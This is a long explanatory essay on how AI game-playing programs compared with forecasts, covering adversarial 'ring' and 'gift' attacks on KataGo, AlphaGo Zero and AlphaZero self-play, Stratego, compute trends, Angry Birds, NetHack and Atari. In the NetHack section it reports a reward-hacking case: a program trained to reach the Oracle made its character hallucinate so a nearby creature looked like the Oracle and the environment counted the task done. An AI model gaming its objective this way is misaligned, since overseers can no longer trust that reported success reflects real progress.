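| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

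All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker used a new method, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids its planned recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. The arms race also almost completely stopped every earlier attacker. Its weakness was that, over the whole experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. Training against a varied population might also help, as with the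 exploiter agents in AlphaStar's league.

More recent work has not settled whether the flaw is fixed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the attack on KataGo and offers a more efficient way to search for situations in which a program plays badly, but it does not report a fix. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that programs trained by self-play on small poker games do badly when an attacker takes away some of their options, even after much more training. That attack changes the rules, unlike Pelrine's, which used legal moves. The ring results for May 2024 therefore seem to be the latest direct evidence, and they may not hold for today's KataGo.

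### Did the programs deserve to be called superhuman?

One view is that the forecasts of victory came true and these attacks don't change that. Rémi Coulom and David Levy predicted when a program would beat strong professionals or reach champion level, and neither predicted a program that could never be tricked. Unlike any human opponent, the attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program and consult its network before each move. Nobody has tested a human champion that way, and a champion might have blind spots too.

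The other view is that researchers tested programs too narrowly before declaring them superhuman. Brown and Sandholm called Libratus superhuman in the title of their paper, based on 120,000 hands against four people. In ordinary competition, players study their opponents' past games and prepare for their weaknesses. A program that loses 14 of 15 games to a prepared human expert is not better than humans in every sense that matters, even if it easily beats professionals who play normally.

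Pelrine's wins are the strongest evidence for this second view, because he played under normal conditions. That KataGo was a frozen copy is also a weaker excuse than it seems. A human champion who lost to a ring would avoid the next one, but Wu had about 17 months to retrain KataGo before the May 2024 version, and it still lost to new rings. Pelrine did need a computer to discover the attack, though, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the flaw in the roughly three years KataGo had been public.

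The first view is right about how to score the old forecasts. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie lost under the agreed rules, and a flaw found in another program in 2022 doesn't make Coulom's forecast of ten years any more accurate. The second view is right that the word "superhuman" can mislead, because readers may take it to mean that no human can win.

### What this means for writing a forecast question

A forecasting question about victory should name the opponent, the number of games and the playing conditions, so that the result settles it permanently. For example, the question "By the end of 2016, will a program win a five-game match against a player ranked in the world's top ten?" would have resolved as yes on 12 March 2016, and later discoveries would not have changed that answer.

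A question about whether a program is unbeatable should specify whether the attacker can consult the program's network, how much computing power the attacker may use and whether the developers can retrain the program in response. It should also specify the scoring rules, because the passing trick worked only under computer scoring, and the program's search setting, which can change the answer by itself. For example, the separately trained attacker won at least half its games against the program from the nine-round arms race when that program used 512 visits, but fewer than half when it used 4,096.

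Whether human attackers can beat a program is a separate question from whether other programs can, since it might resist every prepared expert and still lose to another program. A useful standard from Tseng and colleagues is that nobody should be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid.

Even when a question about whether a program can be beaten is careful, a "yes" is easier to establish than a "no". One reliable attack proves that the program is beatable, but a deadline that passes without one may only mean that few people looked. Someone who asked in 2021 whether a human expert could regularly beat KataGo would have seen two years pass without a known case. A prize for successful attackers would make a "no" more informative, because people would have had a reason to try.

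## What experiments show about self-play, simulators and computing power

Self-play left KataGo with a flaw that an expert could exploit by hand, but it also made the program far stronger than professionals who play normally. Many of the AI victories came within a few years, or even months, of a well-equipped laboratory taking up the game. Developers have tested what made such fast progress possible by removing or replacing one part of a program at a time.

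### Unlimited practice against an equal opponent

A program that learns only from human games is limited by how many have been recorded. AlphaGo's collection from the KGS server held 160,000 games. A simulator can generate games without such a limit, and the data needs no human labeling, because the rules determine who won and training can attach that result to every position in the game.

Self-play adds an opponent of the right strength. A player who wins nearly every game learns little from the results. In the units of information theory, the result of an even game carries 1 bit. If the learner wins 99% of the time, the result carries only

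−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

so it takes about 12 such games to learn as much. A fixed opponent is too strong at first and too weak later, while a copy of the learner always stays level with it.

The result of a 200-move Go game gives a program very little feedback on its individual moves. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the programs that beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, got more feedback by also learning from its own search.

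### How search taught AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random play and gave it no human games. A single network took the board position as input and produced a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Before each move in self-play, Monte Carlo tree search used the network to guide 1,600 tries at continuing the game. The share of tries that went to each move became a second set of probabilities, π, which were usually better than *p* because the search looked ahead.

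Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) × ln *p*(*a*) + *c* × (sum of squared weights)

where *z* is the actual result and the sum runs over every move *a*. The first term pulls the value towards the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. The last term, with *c* set to 0.0001, keeps the network's weights small so that it is less likely to memorize games.

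Suppose that a position has two sensible moves. The network gives each 50% and puts the value at 0.2, the search prefers the first move by 90% to 10%, and the player goes on to win. Leaving out the last term, the loss is

(1 − 0.2)² − (0.9 × ln 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.5) ≈ 1.33

If training moves the network to 80% and 20%, with a value of 0.4, the loss falls to

(1 − 0.4)² − (0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.72

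The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better targets, and so on.

AlphaGo Zero's best version played 25,000 games per round of training. A newly trained version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. An equally strong version would score that high only about 2% of the time, so a worse version rarely replaced a better one by luck.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100–0. It ran on 4 TPUs, while the older program used 48. A program with less than a 97% chance of winning each game would win all 100 less than 5% of the time.

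### What each part contributed

DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings below for play with and without search come from that run. For the two comparisons of network design, it trained each design on the same self-play games and used the same search.

| Change | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Searching for five seconds a move instead of playing the network's first choice | 2,130 |
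| A residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train | Over 600 |
| One network for both moves and values instead of two | About 600 |

Changing the network design added about 1,200 points with the same training games. But search contributed most, both during play and as the source of the training targets.

To test the value of human games, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of KGS players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of whether human games hold a program back, because it didn't rely on imitation alone. It began with human games and then trained by the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it also used hand-written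 features, which may have been what held it back. The experiments show that human games were unnecessary in Go, but leave open whether they were harmful.

AlphaGo Zero had some built-in knowledge. DeepMind gave it the exact rules, which its search needed to work out the position after each move, and used the symmetry of the board to get eight training examples from each position. Human beginners learn early to read ladders, capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to do so only late in training.

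### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, without the symmetry trick. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) announced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published longer matches in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In chess it won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6 against the champion program Stockfish, a score of

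(155 + 839/2) / 1,000 ≈ 57%

which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero had scored 64%, which corresponds to about 100. That match gave both programs a fixed minute per move, while the later one used long time limits and gave Stockfish the hardware of a computer championship. The change in conditions may therefore account for half of the original lead.

AlphaZero's chess result mattered because the program needed no chess expertise. Ordinary chess programs had already been better than any human for years. Plaat notes that game-specific programs had worked well in chess and shogi, and that AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong.

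AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games. That came to 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on one chip. The 13 days of training in Go came to about 178 years on one chip. Training was fast because thousands of games could run at once.

### Stratego, a later test with hidden information

Stratego is a game of hidden information, unlike chess, shogi and Go. Two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, then try to capture the other's flag. A piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so a program can't track every possibility as poker programs do.

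Self-play can also cycle between strategies, as it can in StarCraft. DeepMind's program DeepNash reduced this problem by changing the reward, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A player who chooses an action with probability π(*a*), when a reference strategy would choose it with probability ρ(*a*), pays a penalty of

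0.2 × ln(π(*a*) / ρ(*a*))

and the opponent gains the same amount. Choosing an action 90% of the time when the reference chooses it 50% of the time costs 0.12, on a scale where a win is worth 1. In theory, learning then settles on one strategy instead of circling. That strategy becomes the new reference, and repeating the process leads towards a Nash equilibrium.

DeepNash used no human games and almost no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third there. The site's owner, Thorsten Jungblut, said many players had thought no program would ever be real competition for them. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who advised the team, expected DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship too.

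He was only partly right. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports these results and adds that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022. Sokota and colleagues were promoting a rival program, Ataraxos, but the championship results support their view that DeepNash had not reached the top human level.

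Ataraxos did reach it in 2025. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who shares the record for world titles, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only 0.03% of the time (17/2¹⁶). Niemeijer also had a fair chance to find weaknesses, because he knew that the program would not adapt to him and he had three weeks to prepare between games.

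The team kept Ataraxos's learning stable by starting with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reducing both. During a game, a second network guessed the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program played out its options from many such guesses. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218, far less than search added in Go, though the two games' ratings are not directly comparable. Without a penalty for departing from the trained strategy, search lowered the rating to 1,733, because it exploited quirks of the program's own network that other opponents did not share.

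Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training Ataraxos below $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash figure is rough because it relies on one developer's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos played 163 million games and DeepNash about 5.5 billion, or 34 times as many. If DeepNash cost about 500 times as much in total, each of its games cost about 15 times as much (500/34). Much of that difference per game probably comes from newer chips and a custom simulator designed for about 10 million board updates a second. Better learning methods reduced the number of games.

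Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program in seven days on four GPUs to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The team's simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this result does not mean that AlphaStar could have been trained with as little computing power.

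### How much practice the programs needed

The poker developers reported computing in core hours, which combine hardware and time. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Program | Practice | Training hardware | Time | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | About 31 million games | 50 GPUs for the policy network | About a month | 160,000 games |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games | 64 GPUs for the network | 3 days | None |
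| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | 9 hours | None |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 run) | 21 million games | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | 34 hours | None |
| Libratus | — | 15 million core hours | — | Opponents' bet sizes, for overnight repairs |
| Pluribus | — | 12,400 core hours | — | None |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Up to 200 years per agent | 16 TPUs per agent | 14 days | Recorded games |
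| OpenAI Five | Tens of thousands of years | Up to 1,536 GPUs for the network | 180 days, over 10 months | None, but people chose the rewards |
| Cicero | — | — | — | 125,261 games |
| DeepNash | 5.5 billion games | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2–3 months | None |
| Ataraxos | 163 million games | 16 GPUs | 1 week | None |

The AlphaStar figures come from DeepMind's account, as quoted by bit-tech. The OpenAI Five figure is an estimate. According to Berner and colleagues, training processed about a million steps a second, and each step covered 0.133 seconds of play. Over 180 days that comes to about

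133,000 × 180 / 365 ≈ 66,000 years

or less if some steps counted more than once.

Carey (2018) estimates in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to surpass the version that beat Lee Sedol, 50 times the roughly 50,000 games Lee had played in his life. At an hour a game, a person would have to play nonstop for nearly 300 years to reach that number. Carey also says that the original AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, but this counts only the human games, not self-play.

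AlphaGo Zero needed many more games than Lee to learn Go. If it played at a constant rate, it reached Lee's 50,000 games in about 44 minutes. After three hours, when it had played about four times that many, it still captured stones greedily like a human beginner. Part of the difference is that Lee also learned from teachers and from centuries of other people's games. The number of games also understates how much experience AlphaGo Zero needed, because it looked at 1,600 continuations before every move.

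The comparison is similar in StarCraft II. A professional who practised eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of play, so 200 years of play equals about 60 such careers. Simulators let the programs fit this practice into days or weeks, so forecasts based on how quickly people improve were bound to underestimate how quickly the programs would improve.

### The growth in computing power

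OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program that ran on two GPUs, and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

Carey replied that spending could not keep up for long. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and at the same rate of growth a single experiment would cost $200 billion within five or six years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic, telling a congressional committee that the trend should last another five years.

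OpenAI Five gave an early sign that games would not follow the trend. It used about 770 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, while AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,860. If the trend had continued for the 18 months between AlphaGo Zero's publication and the match against OG, the largest run would have used

1,860 × 2^(18/3.4) ≈ 73,000

Berner and colleagues knew of other projects that matched or slightly exceeded theirs, but none on that scale. This test covers only published game programs and their contemporaries. By contrast, Ataraxos later played better than DeepNash at a tiny fraction of the cost.

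### Other explanations for the speed

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the 300,000-fold rise. Carey reports that the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, computing became 3 to 20 times cheaper over the roughly five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which leaves at least a 15,000-fold increase that falling prices don't explain. Specialized chips such as TPUs may have lowered costs faster than general computing prices fell, but OpenAI attributed most of the rise to researchers using more chips at once and paying for them.

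The blog Bayesian Investor makes a stronger case for hardware, arguing that with 2020 hardware, researchers could have found AlphaGo Zero's method by trial and error using what they knew in 2015. This is plausible, because the ingredients were simple and cheap computing makes it easier to test ideas. But DeepMind had the program working in 2017, so it did not have to wait for hardware to become that cheap. The ablations also show large gains from network design with the training games held fixed.

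Money and staff mattered most for being first. Money can bring a result forward by some years, but it can't replace a good method. In 2017, DeepMind could afford a $10 million experiment that a university group could not. But a large budget was not enough in Stratego, where Ataraxos, with six authors, succeeded after DeepNash, with 34, fell short. The smaller team had better chips and could learn from published work, including DeepMind's.

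A last explanation, which fits only some programs, is that the range of human skill is narrow compared with what a program can gain, so a program that reaches amateur level will soon pass the champion. In a day and a half, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But earlier Go programs improved slowly for decades and then stalled well short of the professionals. AlphaStar stopped below the champions, and in Stratego a win over the best player came three years after DeepNash reached expert level. A program crosses the human range quickly only if its method is already improving quickly, so the narrowness of the range can't explain why the method improves.

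### The conditions that each game met

Self-play works best when software can apply the exact rules, the game has a clear winner, there are only two sides, and simulation is fast.

| Game | Exact rules | Clear winner | Two sides | Fast simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-limit hold'em | Yes | Yes, measured in chips | Only heads-up | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes, but after thousands of actions | Yes | Only with many copies at once |
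| Dota 2 | Yes | Yes, but after about 20,000 steps | Yes, as teams | Only with many copies at once |
| Diplomacy | For orders, not for conversation | Often a shared result | No, seven | For orders, not for conversation |

Go and heads-up poker met all four conditions, and programs mastered both without learning from human games. OpenAI Five needed rewards that people had chosen. Vinyals and colleagues relied on human games for AlphaStar, and Cicero's developers did the same, because pure self-play had done badly in StarCraft and Diplomacy.

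The conditions are only a partial guide to a game's difficulty. StarCraft II and Dota 2 have similar entries in the table, but only the StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, relied on human games. Six-player poker has more than two sides, yet Pluribus won using self-play and search. The dungeon game NetHack has exact rules and a fast simulator, but it has been hard for learning programs for other reasons.

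## Games where AI came later than expected: Angry Birds and NetHack

Angry Birds looked like an easy game for AI in 2016. Some of the survey's respondents gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within ten years, and those who gave dates instead expected it to happen by about 2020. Computer scientists had been holding a contest with that aim since 2012, but no program had achieved it by June 2023.

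### The Angry Birds competition

In Angry Birds, players launch birds from a slingshot at structures of wood, ice and stone, and must destroy every pig in the level with the birds provided. They choose the angle and speed of each shot and, for some birds, when to trigger a special ability. Jochen Renz, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, organized the first contest for Angry Birds programs, held in Sydney. According to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*, it drew 16 contestants, and teams had five weeks to write a program. Renz said that in Angry Birds, unlike chess, "you have no idea what will happen". In *AIBIRDS*, he states the goal as a program that plays as well as the best humans or better.

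The competition ran every year until at least 2019 (*Using Restart Heuristics to Improve Agent Performance in Angry Birds* (2019)). According to *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018), the programs had 30 minutes in each round to play eight new levels, in any order and as often as they liked. They received only screenshots, as a human player would, but the organizers supplied vision software that located the birds, blocks and pigs.

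Ten teams entered in 2017. Six of the programs chose among prewritten strategies, such as hitting explosives or knocking away the blocks that held up a structure. Two built their own physics simulation of the level, tried many shots in it and played the best one. The other two used reinforcement learning.

The best programs then played against people attending the host conference. In 2017 each player had ten minutes for four new levels.

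| Contest | Best program compared with the human players |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Half of the people did better |
| 2014 | A third did better |
| 2015 and 2016 | It finished among the top eighth |
| 2017 | All but one of the 45 people did better |

The results up to 2016 help explain why researchers were optimistic. The share of people who did better than the best program had fallen from a half to about an eighth in two years, or by half each year on average. But even at that rate, the share would have needed another seven years, until 2022, to fall to one in a thousand:

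1/8 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 1/1,000

People at a computer science conference are also not the world's best Angry Birds players. The trend was therefore weak evidence for a date of 2020.

In 2017, the best program, PlanA+, solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540 points, while the best human scored 178,290. The organizers had made that year's levels much harder, so the result does not mean that the programs had got worse, but it suggests that their earlier gains depended on familiar kinds of levels.

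The survey's published summary put success three years away, which Stephenson and colleagues called "a severe underestimation of the challenges and complexities involved". They gave no date of their own, but they were right that three years was too short. By contrast, the Go specialist Rémi Coulom had been too pessimistic about progress in Go.

### Physics, new levels and practice

The programs may have played poorly because they had to infer the physics. A program can't look up an object's mass or friction, so it has to guess how a structure will fall. The two programs with their own simulations sometimes chose foolish shots because the simulated physics differed from the game's. They still finished second and third, so an approximate simulation was useful.

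Many of the failures came from poor planning instead. In one level, a player had to knock out wooden supports so that stone blocks would fall and expose the pig to the next bird. Human players could see this easily, but no program solved the level. Most programs aimed every bird at a pig or an explosive without considering later birds.

There is better evidence that new levels were a problem. The organizers also tested the programs on 42 levels from the original game, which the teams could practise on beforehand. AngryBNU, which used deep reinforcement learning, scored 1,382,540 points on these, nearly as many as a simple program that fired at random pigs (1,439,660). It scored zero on the competition's new levels. Stephenson and colleagues thought its training had fitted it too closely to the levels it practised on. A technical fault may have contributed, since even random shots had cleared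 some of the original levels.

Neural networks did only a little better the next year. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes DQ-Birds, which solved three of eight levels in the 2018 quarter-finals, the best result by a neural program up to then. It scored 185,869 points, less than half of the leader's 405,260. The leader was the 2017 version of a program called Eagle's Wing, which finished ahead of the 2018 version. Eight levels are a small sample, but these results don't suggest rapid progress.

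Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of practice levels, which the competition's version of the game did not have. The real game is not open source, so researchers could not easily turn it into a fast simulator. But this obstacle would not have stopped a rich company. Suppose that one attempt at a level takes a minute. A program could then make 4.9 million attempts, as many as AlphaGo Zero's practice games in its three-day run, in

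4,900,000 / (60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 9.3 years

on one copy of the game, or in three and a half days on a thousand copies. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program on games that ran at only half real-time speed. For levels, a lab could have used a clone of Angry Birds and the programs that generated levels for it, which the organizers had been collecting in a second contest since 2016.

Limited effort is the best remaining explanation for why the obstacles lasted so long. The 2017 entrants came almost entirely from universities, and none came from a leading AI lab. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* reports that students programmed BamBirds, the runner-up in 2018.

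### Was Angry Birds feasible all along?

The survey asked what a lab could do, not what any lab had done, so someone defending the forecast can argue that Angry Birds was feasible by 2020 and that nobody tried.

A hobbyist's success at another game makes this more plausible. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program for Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. 8e9f professed not to know much about deep learning, but wrote a simulator and trained the program with AlphaZero's methods on a desktop computer. After about a month and 13.8 million practice games, the program won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty. So a game can lack a strong program mainly because nobody has built one. But the rules of a card game are easier to copy exactly than the physics of Angry Birds.

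General models give more direct evidence about 2026. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, without a walkthrough. The game paused while the model was processing. Such pauses would matter less in Angry Birds, where the player can think between shots anyway.

The task was therefore probably feasible by mid-2026, as the 90% forecast required. The 2020 date is much harder to defend, given how badly neural programs did in 2017 and 2018. "Nobody tried" is also too convenient as a general defence, because it can excuse almost any forecast that came too early. If only effort was missing, programs should have quickly mastered the hard games that well-funded researchers did work on. NetHack is a good test because it had a fast simulator and a large lab worked on it.

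### How NetHack works

NetHack is a dungeon game in which letters and symbols represent the map and its monsters. The player must descend more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the top, and then travel through further worlds to offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and death is permanent. Winning games can last hundreds of thousands of steps, according to a report on the 2021 NetHack Challenge quoted in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026).

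Even rare mistakes greatly reduce the chance of winning a game this long. Suppose a game lasts 37,000 turns, about as long as the first win by a language model, with the same risk of death in every 1,000 turns.

| Risk of death per 1,000 turns | Chance of surviving 37,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9³⁷ ≈ 2% |
| 5% | 0.95³⁷ ≈ 15% |
| 1% | 0.99³⁷ ≈ 69% |

A player who steadily becomes more careful will therefore seem to get nowhere for a long time and then start winning quite suddenly.

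Losses in NetHack are also hard to learn from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an action in one part of the dungeon can have unexpected consequences far away, so a program struggles to work out which of its actions mattered. People take years to master the game unless they read guides.

### Hand-written bots against neural networks

In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers and their colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets programs play the real game at high speed. The next year, researchers held the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. Entrants could write rules by hand or train neural networks. The hand-written bots won clearly, and the best of them had a median game score almost three times that of the best neural entry. No entrant came close to completing the game.

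However, Ryan and colleagues count two hand-written programs that had won NetHack by 2020, both in an earlier version of the game. One of them, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick that the developers soon blocked. So NetHack had been hard mainly for learning programs, and a fast simulator had not been enough for them to win.

When a program plays Go against itself, every game has a winner, so even beginner-level play produces useful examples of winning, but a beginner at NetHack almost never wins. Researchers can reward smaller achievements instead, but then a program may collect the reward without making real progress. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to reach a character called the Oracle. The program learned to make its own character hallucinate, which makes the game show creatures with the wrong appearance.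 When a creature next to it looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete.

Training from scratch has since improved on simpler games of this kind. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network on Craftax, a fast research game that borrows from NetHack. After 20 billion steps, the network earned 71% of the highest possible reward and reached the sixth dungeon level. Training used PPO, the standard algorithm also used to train OpenAI Five.

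### Language models ascend in 2026

Language models are trained on text that includes writing about NetHack, so they don't have to learn everything about the game by trial and error. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) introduced NetPlay, the first agent to play NetHack using a language model that had not been trained to play it.

In 2025 Paglieri and colleagues published BALROG, which tests language models on six games and puzzle environments, including NetHack. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the model reaches. The benchmark converts these into the share of human players at that point who went on to win. A score of 20% therefore means that the model reached a point from which one in five human players won, not that it won a fifth of its games.

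*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the best results on this measure. The researchers' own system, also called PRO-LONG, keeps a file of everything that happens, which the model can search by writing code.

| Model and setup | Best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, a set of tools for NetHack, in 37 games | 12.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in BALROG's standard setup, in 5 games | 20.6% |
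| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG, first game | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG, best of five games in a row | 40.8% |

These are the best games, and typical ones went much worse. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.6's best score in each series of five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the saved record. The model learned from its earlier deaths, but all five games in a series used the same random seed, so part of what it learned may have been the layout of one dungeon.

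On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny had it play as a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). OpenAI had released the model only 18 days earlier (release date from Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). In January, Kenny had believed that a person would have to design the right tools for a language model very carefully, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own, and Kenny did not read the code.

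The same model had reached at most 20.6% on BALROG, so the setup made a very large difference. BALROG's standard agent sees its last 16 observations and has no tools, while Kenny's agent could write programs for tedious tasks, keep notes in files and consult the game's source code. Many human players read the source too, but the win does not show that the model could have worked out NetHack's secrets by itself. The agent also won only one of three games, with a character type that suits beginners.

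Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis describe such wins as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons. In November 2026 they reported that their system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of random seeds, with a median time of under two minutes among the games it finishes. The system explores many possible continuations of a game, guided by strategies that AI agents helped write. A death ends only one continuation, so the system does not face the same risk as a player with a single life. Its speed suggests that permanent death is a large part of why NetHack is hard, although the strategies also helped.

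### Montezuma's Revenge and 20 minutes of Atari

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. In January 2017 Miles Brundage gave a 70% chance that a program would reach superhuman scores in it by the end of the year. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.49.

The difficulty is that the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, and many mistakes are fatal. Suppose that reaching a key takes ten correct choices and a beginner gets each right one time in five. The chance of reaching it by luck is

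(1/5)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

If the game rewarded each correct choice separately, the beginner could learn them one at a time in about 50 tries.

Researchers overcame this about a year later than Brundage had expected. In October 2018, OpenAI announced a program that beat the average human score by giving itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A month later, researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore, which saved promising positions and restarted from them, so that dying lost little progress, as with the Antithesis system. A version with some built-in knowledge of the game beat the human record.

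The survey's quick-learning task, which had a median date of 2021, instead limited practice to 20 minutes. Most Atari programs needed far more. DeepMind's Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human benchmark on all 57 of its games, which is about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second.

EfficientZero came much closer in 2021. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human benchmark. That was six times the practice the survey allowed, though the people who set the benchmark were probably better than novices. So the forecast was too early, but perhaps not by much.

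### Learning an unfamiliar game in ten minutes

A benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the survey's task of reaching a novice's level at a random computer game within ten minutes, though no test matches it exactly. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

The nonprofit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on these games, and each attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games that ARC Prize keeps partly private when it could carry its reasoning over from one step to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. In a run with its reasoning carried over, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

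These games are simpler than most commercial ones. They wait for the player to act, and the same action always has the same effect. Speed is still a problem in real-time games, as the pauses in Portal show. Long games may also be harder to learn. When Epoch AI had three models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times each, the models' scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's. But all three models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

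GPT-6 Astra's results came a few months after mid-2026, and the survey's definition allows an extra year. It therefore seems likely that the random-game task was feasible by the deadline, at least if the game may pause. In that case, the median forecast of 25% was too low.

### What made these games slower

The table compares these tasks with Go as AlphaGo Zero learned it.

| Task | How often a beginner gets a useful reward | Same start every time | Limit on practice | Serious work by large labs |
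|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Every game | Yes | None | Yes |
| Angry Birds | On easy levels | No | None, but practice is slow | No |
| NetHack | Often for small achievements, almost never for winning | No | None | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Very rarely | Yes | None | Yes |
| Atari, quick learning | Depends on the game | Mostly | 20 minutes | Some |
| Random game | Depends on the game | No | 10 minutes | Yes, by 2026 |

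None of these differences explains every delay. Montezuma's Revenge starts the same way each time, so its rare rewards were the main problem. Programs solved the game within about two years of Brundage's forecast. NetHack combines rare wins with a new dungeon each game and a single long life, and it took learning programs six years from the release of the simulator.

Minecraft shows how much easier a long game becomes when players can return after dying. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four AI agents the goal of killing the dragon at the end of the game. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they died 605 times, or about once every three minutes:

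1,634 minutes / 605 ≈ 2.7

In NetHack, the first of those deaths would have ended the game.

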